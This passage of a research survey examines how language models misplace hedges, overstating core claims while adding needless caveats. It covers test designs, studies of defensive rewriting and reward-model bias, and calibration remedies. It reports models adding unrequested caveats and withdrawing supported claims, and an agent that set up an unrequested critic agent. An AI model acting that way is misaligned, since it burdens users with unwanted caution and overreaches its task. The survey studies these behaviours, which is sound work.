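After the training, both models sounded much less sure, hesitating and correcting themselves more, while their intrinsic confidence barely changed. This is good evidence that a model can pick up cautious language as a style. The caution may still have been warranted. Before the training, Qwen2.5 scored 0.91 on the olympiad problems because it both sounded and was almost certain, but the score doesn't measure whether a small model should be that sure about such hard problems.

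These results also do not show which claims the models hedge. Each chain's score is a plain average over its steps, so a side remark counts as much as the step that settles the answer. The closest thing to a test is whether faithfulness changes towards the end of a chain, where the conclusion usually is. It fell slightly for DeepSeek-R1-8B and rose for QwQ-32B. Readers may also never see hedges in the reasoning, because many people look only at the final answer.

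### Whether both faults occur in the same answer

The evidence that models overstate core claims is fairly good. The work on summaries examined conclusions directly and included a human comparison, and Full Fact found something similar in answers to ordinary questions. But not all models do this, since Claude's summaries were about as restrained as the abstracts.

The evidence for needless caveats on peripheral claims is much weaker. Bakhshi found cautious wording that had little basis, as did Gani and colleagues, and the defensive rewriting by GPT models covered in section 8 may be related. But neither study separated peripheral claims from core ones. An essay that concludes that free will is "deeply nuanced" has an empty caveat on its core claim, which is the reverse of selective hedging.

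Even reliable figures for each fault would not show how often the two occur together. Suppose 60% of a model's answers overstated a core claim and 50% hedged a minor one needlessly. Between 10% and 50% of the answers could then contain both faults, with 30% expected if the faults were unrelated. A higher figure would suggest a common cause, while a lower one would suggest that overstating conclusions tends to go with hedging little in general.

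No published study appears to have measured both faults in the same answers. The quickest way to start might be with the summaries that Peters and Chin-Yee collected, because their conclusions are already labeled. A tester would still need to rate the hedges on the other claims and check them against the original articles. The experts' summaries of the same articles would also give a human baseline, which a tester needs to judge whether an average score of 0.3 is unusual.

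## Changing the evidence, the question or the request to see whether hedges follow

Ratings of ordinary answers, even with the regression from section 6, can show only that a model tends to hedge some kinds of claim more than others. To find out what a hedge depends on, a tester has to change one thing at a time and check whether the hedge on the same claim changes. The evidence test changes the evidence, and a well-calibrated model should change its hedge in response. The role test changes only the question, making the claim more or less central, and the hedge should stay the same. The request test changes only the instruction, and its results are harder to interpret because some instructions are good reasons to take more care.

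### The evidence test

The tester asks the same question twice, each time with a different short summary of the research in the prompt. For magnesium, one summary could describe ten large, careful trials, and the other could describe two trials with 55 participants and serious methodological weaknesses. Both should give the same effect, that people fell asleep 17 minutes sooner, so that only the strength of the evidence differs. They should also be the same length and appear in the same place in the prompt, because *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* found that just moving the evidence within a prompt could change its measurements.

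With the strong summary, "magnesium shortens the time it takes to fall asleep" is a fair sentence, but with the weak one it needs a "may". Suppose the tester rates the evidence at 0.90 and 0.35, and the model's expressed confidence falls from 0.95 to 0.60. Its response to the evidence is then

(0.95 − 0.60) / (0.90 − 0.35) = 0.64

A response of 0 would mean that the model's wording did not change when the evidence did, and a response of 1 would mean that it changed as much as the evidence. The numbers are still judgements, but the tester wrote both summaries and so knows which one presents stronger evidence.

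The model may have been trained on real research about magnesium and so discount an invented summary. Repeating the test with a made-up supplement avoids this problem. The tester should also vary the evidence for minor claims, because a model that hedges selectively might adjust its wording for those but not for the central ones.

*Don't Pick a Winner* (Pham Van and Tran, 2026) presents a benchmark built on the same principle. It keeps each question fixed and changes only the information the model receives, which can be correct, lack the key fact, contain a wrong answer, or contain both right and wrong answers. Given wrong information, two models answered correctly on only 8% and 12% of the questions they could answer unaided, so supplied material clearly affects what models write. The benchmark scores answers as right, wrong or withheld and doesn't record hedges. But a hedging test could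 usefully add a condition like its mixed one, by giving the model two large trials that disagree.

Models can react very differently to weak evidence. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026) gave four open models passages about questions that each had already answered wrongly from memory. When the passages contained the answer, all four models gave a definite answer at least 97% of the time. When the passages were on a similar topic but lacked the answer, Gemma gave a definite answer 42% of the time, Qwen3.5 44%, gpt-oss 67% and Nemotron 99%, which for Nemotron was about as often as when the answer was there. These are not hedging rates, because a definite answer can still contain a hedge and because most trials included the model's earlier mistake in the conversation.

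### Questions with a missing detail

The closest published experiment that recorded hedges is *Wrong with Confidence*, which found that 75.3% of wrong answers had no hedge (section 1). The researchers asked five open-weight models 142 factual questions in two forms, one complete and one without the person or thing the question was about. For example, a question about Geronimo's tribe became "Of which tribe was this chief?", and the answer key stayed the same.

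The models asked for clarification or declined to answer on 34% of the incomplete questions. When they answered, 52.0% of their answers were wrong, compared with 39.1% for the complete questions. Hedges appeared in 27.3% of wrong answers to incomplete questions and 22.3% of wrong answers to complete ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.27). The models stated what they had assumed or noted that something was missing in only 27 of their 471 answers to incomplete questions.

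Looking only at wrong answers understates how much the wording changed. A lucky guess has no better evidence behind it than an unlucky one, so it needs a hedge just as much. Among correct answers, the share with a hedge doubled from 8.2% to 16.4%. The published rates imply that, across right and wrong answers together, the models hedged about 14% of answers to complete questions and 22% of answers to incomplete ones. They responded to the missing detail, but not nearly enough, since more than three quarters of their guesses still had no hedge. Part of the increase may also come from which questions they chose to answer.

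The labels also need some care. The raters put "likely" in the same category as a plain statement, so a few of the "unhedged" answers contained a mild hedge. The raters at first agreed poorly about hedges (section 4), but agreed completely after rereading the definitions and rating the answers again. Even labels both raters agreed on could be wrong. When judging accuracy, both had counted many requests for clarification as wrong answers, and the researchers had to correct 247 labels before the analysis.

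The experiment has two shortcomings as a test of whether hedges follow the evidence. Removing a detail makes the question unclear, which isn't quite the same as weakening the evidence for one claim. The answers were also short, and each got a single label, so the results can't show which claims the models hedged (section 1).

### A role test on one claim

A role test on magnesium could use claim 1, that magnesium shortens the time it takes to fall asleep. The tester asks "Will magnesium help me fall asleep?" in some conversations and "Can magnesium upset my stomach?" in others. The claim is core to the first answer and peripheral to the second, but the trials behind it are the same, so its hedge should be the same.

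Without further instruction, a model answering the stomach question may not mention sleep. The tester can add an instruction to both questions: "Cover falling asleep, digestion and food sources, in that order, with one sentence on each." However, asking for a point makes it a little less peripheral. The tester could instead collect many free answers and keep those that mention sleep, but the model might mention it mainly when it is confident enough to say something definite.

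The table shows invented results for 20 answers to each question. As before, expressed confidence is 0.95 for "shortens" and 0.60 for "may shorten". The evidence rating is 0.35 throughout.

| Question | Role of the sleep claim | "Shortens" | "May shorten" | Mean expressed confidence | Confidence gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will magnesium help me fall asleep? | Core | 17 | 3 | 0.90 | +0.55 |
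| Can magnesium upset my stomach? | Peripheral | 5 | 15 | 0.69 | +0.34 |

The claim's expressed confidence rose by 0.21 when it became core to the answer, although the evidence stayed the same. If the claim's role made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur only about three times in 10,000 (by Fisher's exact test). This is strong evidence that the role mattered for this claim and these two questions, but a conclusion about the model would need many such pairs. Some pairs should use well-supported claims, such as the one about diarrhoea, which the model should state plainly in both answers.

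The model might also narrow the claim when sleep is the subject, for example by reporting only the results of the two small trials. The narrower claim needs its own evidence rating (section 7), because counting it as an unhedged version of claim 1 would penalise the model for being precise.

The claim's position in the answer also matters. Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025), in *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers*, gave 16 fairly small models 600 queries that each asked for five facts. Accuracy fell from 51% for the first fact requested to 30% for the fifth. If the sleep claim came first in one answer and last in the other, lower confidence in it when it came last might be justified. The instruction fixes the order to prevent this, and the tester can repeat the whole test with the order reversed.

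If the tester also asks the model how sure it is of the claim, the claim must be worded the same way each time. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) reports that a model's stated confidence in a correct answer changes with how the answer is written.

The closest published work to a role test is *UNCLE*, a benchmark by Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) with about 4,000 questions that call for long answers and more than 20,000 that call for short ones. They ask for the same fact twice, once by itself and once as one of several points in a longer answer. The long-answer questions list the points to cover because models otherwise choose different ones and, according to the paper, often express uncertainty about unimportant details. That describes selective hedging fairly well, but the paper mentions it as a reason for the design and gives no figures for it.

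Yang and colleagues then compared the wording of each fact in the two settings. Llama 3 8B stated 92% of the facts without expressing uncertainty in either setting, and a small Mistral model did so for 85%. Each model expressed uncertainty in both settings for less than 1% of the facts, although every prompt told it to say when it was unsure. Training made the models express much more uncertainty, but often in only one setting. These are old models, and each fact in the long answers was one of several requested points, so it wasn't clearly peripheral. The comparison also changes the answer's length along with the fact's role.

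### Why the role test needs the evidence test beside it

A model that always writes "magnesium shortens the time it takes to fall asleep" would pass the role test because its wording never changes, and so would a model that puts "may" in every sentence. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* makes the general point that a constant output would look perfectly stable, so a useful measure must also respond to evidence. The table shows how to read the two tests together.

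| When the evidence gets weaker | When the claim becomes core | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| More hedging | No change | Hedges follow the evidence |
| No change | No change | The model has a fixed style |
| No change | Less hedging | Hedges follow the claim's role |
| More hedging | Less hedging | Both affect the wording |

We would expect the last two rows from a model that hedges selectively, but they don't prove that it does, because a model could sound surer of its core claims without overstating them. The confidence gap shows whether it overstates them. In the invented results above, the gap is positive in both answers and larger when the claim is core.

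### The request test

The request test changes only the instruction and keeps the question and evidence the same. A tester could ask the magnesium question alone, then add "Please be scientifically accurate" or "A pharmacist will check this answer." If the model then adds "may" to its claims about sleep, it could evidently have expressed that doubt all along. If it adds hedges only to the claims about leafy greens and muscle function, the answer sounds more cautious but is just as certain about sleep.

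A change of genre can affect certainty. *From 'May' to 'Is'* had five models paraphrase single sentences from scientific papers or rewrite them as New York Times reporting. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed the certainty of 48% of the sentences when paraphrasing and 75% when writing news. Across the five models, adding instructions to preserve the meaning, invent nothing and keep the original certainty reduced the share of altered news sentences from 64% to 42%. Increases and decreases in certainty became about equally common, so an instruction can correct a model's average tendency while leaving many individual claims more or less certain than the original.

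In *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran the most detailed test so far of how the request affects hedging. They had 12 models rewrite 77 paragraphs from 20 computer science papers that predate ChatGPT. Eight were GPT versions, from GPT-4o to GPT-6-astra, and four came from other developers. Each prompt contained one paragraph, a note on where it appeared in the paper, and a request to revise it so that it would hold up under peer review.

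The researchers counted *ungrounded qualifications*, caveats with no support in the material the model received. These could be statements that the results don't establish something, doubts that the original never raised, or vague limits such as "in the evaluated settings". The researchers also tracked whether the rewrite kept, strengthened, softened, withdrew or left out each of the authors' 482 claims. Softening includes limiting a claim to the conditions tested. The language model DeepSeek-V4-Flash did the labelling. When the researchers planted sentences of known types in the paragraphs, it flagged 97% of the ungrounded qualifications and wrongly flagged 6% of the ordinary claims and grounded limitations.

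The table shows the results for nine of the 12 models. The columns on claims refer to the peer-review request.

| Writer | Ungrounded qualifications per 100 words, polishing only | Same, for peer review | Claims softened | Claims withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original authors | 0.04 | 0.04 | – | – |
| GPT-4o | 0.03 | 0.02 | 15% | 0.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 24% | 0.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 28% | 0.6% |
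| GPT-5.6-sol | 0.02 | 0.31 | 27% | 0.6% |
| GPT-6-astra | 0.03 | 0.94 | 38% | 7.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 15% | 0.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 12% | 0.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.06 | 0.05 | 8% | 0.2% |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.04 | 0.23 | 17% | 1.0% |

When asked only to polish the paragraph, no model used more caveats than the original. With the peer-review request, GPT-6-astra added about one caveat per paragraph. Claude and DeepSeek added very few, and Grok added them mainly to discussion paragraphs. The behavior is therefore not common to all language models, or even to all GPT versions.

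### Nine requests for the same paragraphs

Liao and colleagues next compared nine requests. They tested the first seven in the table below on six models and later tested the last two on three. The figures are for GPT-6-astra.

| Request | Claims softened | Claims withdrawn |
|---|---|---|
| Polish | 9% | 0.2% |
| Polish an internal report | 7% | 0.2% |
| Polish a conference submission | 11% | 0.0% |
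| Make it hold up under peer review | 33% | 6.0% |
| Address concerns a reviewer is likely to raise | 33% | 9.5% |
| Maximise the chance of acceptance | 20% | 0.8% |
| Make it hold up under harsh reviewers | 33% | 5.8% |
| Make it scientifically accurate | 31% | 6.6% |
| State each claim as strongly as the evidence warrants | 31% | 3.1% |

Mentioning a conference made little difference by itself, and prompts that raised the prospect of acceptance had about the same effect as those that raised the prospect of criticism. The request to address reviewers' concerns produced the most ungrounded qualifications, and even GPT-4o and Claude Opus 5.5 added some in response. Models also added them when the prompt didn't mention criticism. When asked for scientific accuracy, GPT-6-astra added about 80% as many as under the peer-review request, and GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 each added the same number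 under both requests. Most of these prompts ask the model to check the claims.

Peters and Chin-Yee found the opposite effect in ChatGPT-4o, whose summaries became broader when it was instructed to be accurate (section 7). The two results come from different models and tasks, so they don't contradict each other, but a tester can't assume that "be accurate" will make every model more careful.

When asked to make claims as strong as the evidence warrants, which is a request for good calibration, GPT-6-astra still added far more ungrounded qualifications than when polishing. Some caution is understandable, since it had only one paragraph and couldn't check the claims. But in a separate experiment, the models received a sheet listing a paper's methods and results and wrote the paragraphs from it. GPT-6-astra again added the most ungrounded qualifications, with at least one in every discussion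 paragraph, so a lack of results can't be the whole explanation.

Repeated criticism had a stronger effect. When the models reviewed a paragraph and revised it to address their own objections, three recent GPT versions withdrew between 11% and 25% of the authors' claims in the first round, while Claude Opus 5.5 withdrew 1.2%. After three rounds, the paragraphs were two to three times their original length.

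### Whether the caution was justified

A caveat can be right even if nothing in its paragraph supports it, because the reason for it may be elsewhere in the paper. Two PhD students therefore checked a sample of rewrites against the full papers, without knowing which model had written each one. The models had produced these rewrites when asked to address reviewers' concerns.

Both students judged 36 of the 60 ungrounded qualifications redundant, 16 warranted and 3 wrong, and they disagreed about the other 5. The redundant ones weren't false, but they added nothing new for a careful reader, often because the original had already limited the claim. This is good evidence that much of the added caution was unnecessary.

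The withdrawn claims suggest the opposite. The students looked at 58 claims from GPT-6-astra's rewrites, most of which the automatic tracker had marked as withdrawn. Both agreed that 18 were withdrawals, and they judged 13 of these warranted and one unnecessary. None of the 18 concerned a claim that both students thought the paper supported. In one case the authors had explained why their method did better on certain datasets, and GPT-6-astra wrote that the comparisons did not establish this. The students agreed with the model because the paper had not separated text length from other differences between the datasets.

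GPT-6-astra also made unnecessary changes. Scores in another paper showed that one kind of summary simplified the science more than another, but the rewrite said that the evidence did not establish how much the first kind simplified it. Both students agreed that four changes affected a supported claim, and they considered all four unnecessary. All 20 changes to claims that both students found overstated or contradicted were warranted.

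GPT-6-astra gave the authors' claims caveats that readers didn't need, but it also weakened conclusions and explanations that needed weakening. It was therefore not simply hedging selectively, which would have left central claims untouched. Liao and colleagues did not rate how central each claim was. GPT-6-astra added fewer ungrounded qualifications to paragraphs that stated a paper's contributions (0.32 per 100 words) than to those that analysed results (1.30) or discussed them (1.32). That might mean it spared the main claims, but contribution paragraphs often just describe what the researchers built, which leaves less to doubt.

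### How AI reviewers and human readers responded

Two AI reviewers, Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, scored the polished paragraphs and the ones revised to address reviewers' concerns. The revised paragraphs scored higher, by 1.22 points out of 10 for GPT-6-astra's revisions. GPT rewrites that a reviewer called too cautious still scored higher on average than the polished versions.

The two versions differed in more than their caveats, so the researchers had another model delete only the ungrounded caveats from 144 revised paragraphs. The overall score fell by an average of 0.82 points, and the soundness score by 1.12. Scores fell more where the deletions were longer, so the drop may partly reflect lost content. Some of the deleted caveats were presumably warranted, as were 16 of the 60 in the students' sample. Still, the reviewers seem to have rewarded caveats that mostly added nothing.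 Section 9 covers whether similar rewards during training produce such caveats.

Four PhD students each read 20 paragraphs by GPT-6-astra, half of them polished and half revised with caveats to address reviewers' concerns. They rated the revised paragraphs harder to read (5.05 against 5.75 out of 7 for ease) and more effort to understand (3.60 against 2.55). They also thought the authors sounded less certain (3.38 against 4.35 out of 5), which was an improvement where a claim had been too strong. The readers answered every comprehension question correctly for both versions, so the questions were too easy to test whether the caveats hid the main point. Four readers are also too few to generalize from.

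### A warning about automatic evidence checks

Liao and colleagues also tried to automate the check against the evidence. They gave DeepSeek-V4-Flash the sheet of methods and results for each paper and had it label every claim as supported, overstated, contradicted, an interpretation, or not covered by the sheet. Two other PhD students then labelled 40 of the claims from the same material. Both agreed with the model's label on 9 of the 12 claims it had marked as supported. They never both agreed with its label on the 12 claims it had marked as overstated or contradicted.

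The judge labeled 30% of the claims that GPT-6-astra withdrew when addressing reviewers' concerns as well supported. Relying on these labels would have changed the study's conclusion, because the withdrawals would have looked much more like needless caution. The researchers discarded the labels and used the check against the full papers instead.

The automatic claim tracker needed correcting too. It marked 46 of the 58 claims in that check as withdrawn, but only 28 looked like withdrawals to any of the students. The tracker had done reasonably well on its other tests, and a second run of the same model gave nearly the same labels, so repeating the run did not reveal the problem.

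The models that Tayebi Arasteh tested also graded evidence badly (section 5), but they had only a sentence about each finding. The judge here had a full list of results and still failed on "overstated", the label that matters most for selective hedging. A tester who uses a model for this step should have people check a sample of each label separately. Most claims in an ordinary answer are well supported, so a judge could agree with people on nearly all claims and still mislabel every overstated one.

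## Finding the cause and moving the hedges to where the doubt is

Once tests have shown that a model hedges selectively, its developer needs to find out why, because a fix aimed at the wrong cause can make matters worse. Training a model to hedge more would help claims 1 and 2 of the magnesium answer but leave the needless hedges on claims 3 to 6. Researchers have good evidence of pressures that push models towards unhedged answers, and weaker evidence of pressures that add caveats. No study appears to have shown that either kind of pressure produces the selective pattern, so the explanations below are conjectures.

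### Raters who prefer answers without hedges

Many developers train chat models with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, a second model, the *reward model*, learns to predict which they will prefer, and the chat model learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. If people dislike hedges, the chat model will learn to leave them out.

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, found signs of this at several stages. Among early GPT and Llama 2 models, those without feedback training expressed doubt more often than certainty, while those with it expressed certainty more often. The researchers also had a reward model score answers about capital cities, varying the opening. Plain statements averaged 4.03, answers that opened by expressing certainty averaged 0.82, and answers that opened by expressing doubt averaged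 −1.86.

The human comparisons behind that reward model showed a much smaller bias. Expressions of doubt appeared in 5.02% of the texts that people rejected and 4.47% of those they chose. Hedged answers may also have been worse, so people could have rejected them for their content. Expressions of certainty were slightly more common in rejected texts too, so raters seem to have favoured plain wording, which claims 1 and 2 use.

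Newer reward models have the same bias. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five, including the one Zhou and colleagues used. They added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to the start of right and wrong answers without otherwise changing them. A sensible reward model would rank a plain right answer first, followed by a hedged right answer, a hedged wrong one and a plain wrong one. All five scored plain wrong answers significantly higher than hedged wrong ones. When only the right answer had a hedge, their accuracy at picking it out fell by an average of 22.6%. Three of the five share a training method, so these are not five independent results.

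Both studies used short answers that each made one claim. A general penalty on hedges would explain why claims 1 and 2 have none, but it would also discourage the hedges on claims 3 to 6. To explain the whole pattern, reward models would have to penalise a hedge more when it falls on the claim that answers the question. A tester could check this by having a reward model score the four versions of the magnesium answer from section 6. If the original scored higher than the version that hedges only the sleep claims, that would be direct evidence that the model rewards selective hedging.

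### Grades that give no credit for doubt

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, blame the way developers grade models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore earns 0.1 points on average, and admitting ignorance earns none. They propose telling the model a confidence threshold *t* and subtracting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each wrong answer. An answer with probability *p* of being right then earns, on average,

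*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

which is above zero only when *p* is greater than *t*. With a threshold of 0.75, a wrong answer costs three points, so guessing no longer pays.

In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) describe the same incentive in the training of reasoning models. They trained a small model on questions that require combining several facts and rewarded it only for right answers. On six other sets of questions, the average gap between its stated confidence and its accuracy rose from 0.40 to 0.46, while its accuracy barely changed.

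This kind of grading encourages guessing, but it doesn't directly encourage models to leave out hedges. A program that looks for the right name gives "It may be Paris" and "It is Paris" the same mark. It also ignores side remarks, so it doesn't encourage or discourage hedging in them. Grading could explain why a model answers "Yes" when nobody knows the answer, but it is a weaker explanation for why the model leaves out a word like "may".

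### Where the needless caveats could come from

The AI reviewers described in section 8 gave higher scores to paragraphs with added qualifications, most of which contained nothing new to a careful reader. A developer who used such a reviewer as a judge in training would teach the model to add these qualifications. Liao and colleagues observed only finished models, and they acknowledge that they cannot tell which aspects of training cause defensive writing.

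Training might well put both kinds of pressure on the same model. One reward model could penalise hedges in direct answers, while a judge of longer texts rewards caveats around the argument. The model could then learn to state its main claim without hedging and to hedge the details around it. This would explain the whole pattern, but it depends on how developers combine their rewards, which outsiders can't see.

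Models could also have learned the caveats from human writing, but people who write about research tend to hedge new claims and state textbook facts plainly, as Hyland's comparison of articles and textbooks suggested. A model that copied them well would hedge in the right places. For human writing to explain the misplaced hedges, models would have to learn how often researchers hedge without learning which claims they hedge. Similarly, the training on worked reasoning described in Section 7 made two models sound more hesitant without making them less confident.

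Safety training is another possible cause. A model that has learned to be careful about medical harm could add "might" and "possibly" to any sentence about side effects or disease, which would explain the hedges on claims 4 and 6. It wouldn't explain the hedge on leafy greens, and there is little evidence for this cause.

Other caveats come from the software around a model. *A Harness Reducing over-Defensive Writing in Agents by Isolating Objections* (Chang, 2026) describes a report-writing agent that set up a second agent to criticise its draft, although the user had not asked for a review. The criticisms then appeared in the report as caveats. In another trial, Chang gave the writing agent a list of possible objections, each with the probability that a normal reader would raise it, and told the agent to ignore the unlikely ones, but one with a probability of 10% still ended up in the text.

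### Observations that would separate the causes

Each explanation predicts something different about when the pattern appears and what makes it go away.

| Suspected cause | What a tester should see if it is right |
|---|---|
| Raters prefer plain answers | Core claims lose their hedges during preference training, and the reward model marks down hedges on core claims most |
| Right-or-wrong grading | The model attempts more questions it can't answer, but its side remarks keep the same hedges |
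| Judges reward caveats | Peripheral hedges multiply only in training runs that use such a judge |
| Imitation of human prose | The pattern exists before preference training and changes with the genre |
| Safety training | Needless hedges cluster on claims about harm |
| Prompt or agent software | The pattern disappears when the same model gets the bare question |
| Ignorance of the evidence | When asked about the research separately, the model describes weak trials as strong |

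Several of these could be true of the same model. The last checks in the table are the easiest because they need only a new conversation. The others need access to the model at different stages of training, which some developers of open models provide.

*MetaFaith* includes scores for three successive training stages of one such model, Tulu 3 8B. When the model was given no instruction about uncertainty, its average cMFG was 0.40 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.40 after preference training and 0.38 after reinforcement learning. The later stages hardly changed how well its wording matched its own confidence. But cMFG doesn't distinguish core claims from peripheral ones, so it would be worth testing the same three models for selective hedging.

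### Changing the prompt or the reward model

The quickest remedy is a better instruction. In *MetaFaith*, a strong model writes an instruction that describes the chat model as good at judging its own certainty and gives examples of hedging language. The chat model receives this instruction before every question, so it needs no retraining. Across the models tested, average cMFG rose by up to 0.30 compared with no instruction, and accuracy stayed about the same. In 83% of comparisons, people preferred the resulting answers to those from a simple request to express uncertainty.

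Much of the gain came from the examples of hedges. On questions about obscure facts, GPT-4o mini scored 0.57 with the simple request, about 0.69 with the examples alone, and 0.75 with the full instruction. A model can also reach 0.75 by sounding half sure of everything (see section 6), and the score can't show whether the model hedged the claims that mattered.

A developer who suspects the reward model can correct it directly. Fein and colleagues recorded a reward model's internal activations for hedged and plain versions of the same answers and took the difference between the two averages as a direction, **p**, scaled to length 1. They then removed that component from the activation **h** of each new answer:

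**h**′ = **h** − (**p** · **h**) **p**

This reduced the bias in all five reward models without significantly lowering their accuracy on a general test. Each reward model now scored plain wording higher when it could already tell the right answer from the wrong one, and hedged wording higher when it couldn't. That is encouraging, because simply rewarding hedges would have raised their scores in both cases. But the correction applies to the score of a whole answer, so a chat model could earn that score by hedging a minor claim, such as the one about leafy greens.

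### Training hedges to match confidence

Eikema and colleagues' Faithful Uncertainty Tuning is designed to work on one claim at a time. The developer splits sampled answers into claims and estimates the model's confidence in each from repeated samples, as in section 5. A table then assigns a hedge to each level of confidence, such as "likely" for 0.55 to 0.70 and "certain" above 0.90. Another model adds the hedges to the answers, and the original model is trained on the result.

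When Eikema and colleagues applied this to OLMo2 13B, its cMFG rose from 0.52 to 0.78. Its accuracy on three sets of questions fell by 0.4 to 3.3 percentage points. The tuned model also dropped the needless remark about whether Woody Allen had a co-director (section 6), though it now called him only "very likely" the director. At least 98% of the training answers made a single claim, so the researchers skipped the splitting step. It is therefore unknown whether the method puts hedges in the right places in longer answers.

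The hedges follow the model's own confidence, so the model from section 1 that was trained on advertisements would learn to call claim 1 "certain". For medical questions, a developer could keep the procedure but base each hedge on a published evidence grade, so that a claim with low-certainty evidence gets a "may" even if the model repeats it consistently.

An earlier method, from *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (Band, Li and colleagues, 2024), scores an answer by how it affects a reader's predictions. Llama 2 7B wrote a paragraph on the topic of each trivia question, and a second model read the paragraph and assigned probabilities to possible answers to the question. The writer's reward was essentially the logarithm of the probability that the reader gave to the right answer. A probability of 0.6 earned a reward of −0.5 and a probability of 0.05 earned −3.0, so confident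 mistakes were penalized heavily.

This reward depends on the part of the paragraph that bears on the reader's question, so it favours core claims without anyone having to label them. Readers of the trained model's text made much better calibrated forecasts than readers of text from a model trained only to be accurate, at similar or better accuracy. The improvement carried over to biographies, which the model had not been trained on, and a check of individual claims there found reasonable calibration throughout the text. For magnesium, the developer would need questions whose correct answer is a probability or a grade, since "Does it work?" has no settled answer to reward.

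Damani and colleagues changed the right-or-wrong reward so that it also depends on stated confidence. If *a* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *q* is the model's stated confidence, the reward is

*a* − (*q* − *a*)²

If an answer has probability *p* of being right and the model states *q*, the average reward is *p*² − (*q* − *p*)². The second term is zero when the model states its true chance of being right, and the first grows with that chance, so the model gets more reward by being both accurate and honest. For an answer with a 35% chance of being right, the average reward is about 0.12 if the model states 0.35 and about −0.24 if it states 0.95.

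On the questions used for training, the average difference between confidence and accuracy was 0.03 with the new reward and 0.37 with the old one. Accuracy was almost the same, at 62.1% and 63.0% respectively. On the six other sets of questions, the difference was 0.21 with the new reward and 0.46 with the old one. But the model outputs one confidence score for its whole answer, separately from the text, so it could still hedge selectively in the text.

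*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) comes closer to a remedy for selective hedging. It describes a small model that gives a confidence for each claim in its solutions to hard mathematics problems. The claims it gave higher confidence were more often correct, whereas the accuracy of leading models' claims was nearly independent of their stated confidence. Mathematics is a convenient subject for this because every step is right or wrong, which isn't true of the evidence on magnesium.

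### Making a weaker claim instead of adding a hedge

A writer who isn't sure that Amelia Earhart was born on 24 July 1897 can write "in 1897" without a hedge. Jiang, Liu and Van Durme (2025), in *Conformal Linguistic Calibration*, automate this way of making claims broader. They sample many answers to a question, group the ones that mean the same, and build larger and larger sets around the most common answer. A model then writes a claim broad enough to cover each set. They use test questions with known answers to determine how broad a claim has to be to keep the error rate below a chosen limit.

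With this method, a 7-billion-parameter model became more accurate than GPT-4o on a difficult set of factual questions. The comparison makes the smaller model look better than it is, since vague answers are easier to get right, but it shows how much accuracy a model can gain by giving less detail.

*When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) applies the idea to longer answers. The model splits its answer into claims and rates its confidence in each. If a claim falls below a confidence threshold, the model writes less specific versions and keeps the most specific one that meets the threshold, or drops the claim if none does. It then reassembles the text.

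To measure how much information survives, the researchers count how many things fit a description. If *M* of the *N* people in a database match a claim, the claim's information is

1 − log *M* / log *N*

Of the 12,352,844 people in Wikidata, 20,313 were born in London, which gives "born in London" an information score of 0.39. "Born in England" is true of 135,340 people and scores 0.28, so replacing "London" with "England" loses a little over a quarter of the information. The researchers then plotted the share of false claims against the information kept, where a smaller area under the curve is better. Making doubtful claims less specific instead of deleting them reduced this area by an average of 21% for biographies and 13% for questions on other subjects. The largest reduction was 35.61%, with GPT-5.2.

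This method evaluates each claim separately, but it applies the same threshold to a birthplace as to the answer's main point. The measure of information also doesn't reflect importance, because a rare detail can score higher than the fact the reader asked for. A developer could set a stricter threshold for core claims.

Claims about research need to be weakened in a different way. "Magnesium affects sleep" is vaguer than claim 1, but it rests on the same two small trials. Reporting only what happened in those trials is more detailed and much better supported (section 7). A model that had learned only to be vague would therefore miss the best correction.

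### Keeping needless objections away from the writer

Chang tackled the opposite fault, unnecessary caveats, with software that divides the work among three agents. A reviewer lists possible objections to a draft, a filter keeps those an ordinary reader would probably raise, and a writer that isn't shown the rejected ones produces the report. Chang had GPT-6.1 Sol expand 25 short business drafts into reports of about 500 words, and another model counted the needless defensive statements.

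| Method | Defensive statements | Unsupported facts | Original claims kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 59 | 2 | 80.35% |
| "Avoid defensive writing" | 7 | 51 | 78.19% |
| Three separate agents | 2 | 0 | 93.12% |

A single sentence of instruction did about as well as the three agents. When Chang told an ordinary writer that it didn't need to consider doubts or claims that weren't in the draft, the reports had one new defensive statement and kept 487 of the 509 original claims (95.7%). The three agents still have an advantage when some objections deserve an answer, because the filter can let those through.

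These figures are preliminary, since they come from only 25 drafts judged by a model. The method also has a drawback for selective hedging, because the writer must not weaken any claim in the draft that the approved objections don't address. If the draft overstates its main claim and the filter rejects the objection to it, the overstatement stays. A developer could avoid this by having the filter always approve objections about the evidence for core claims.

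### How an average can improve while the core claims stay wrong

Many training rewards treat all claims alike, whatever their role in the answer. *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) describes one that adds a point for each correct claim and subtracts a small fixed amount for every claim made. Training with a calibration reward built this way could fix the magnesium answer's peripheral claims first.

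Suppose the reward is 1 minus the average absolute confidence gap. The table applies this reward to the four versions of the answer from section 6, using the same gaps. The last column gives the core claims half the total weight and the peripheral claims the other half.

| Version | Every claim counts equally | Each group counts half |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Peripheral hedges removed | 0.77 | 0.68 |
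| "May" added to the core claims | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Both changes | 0.88 | 0.85 |

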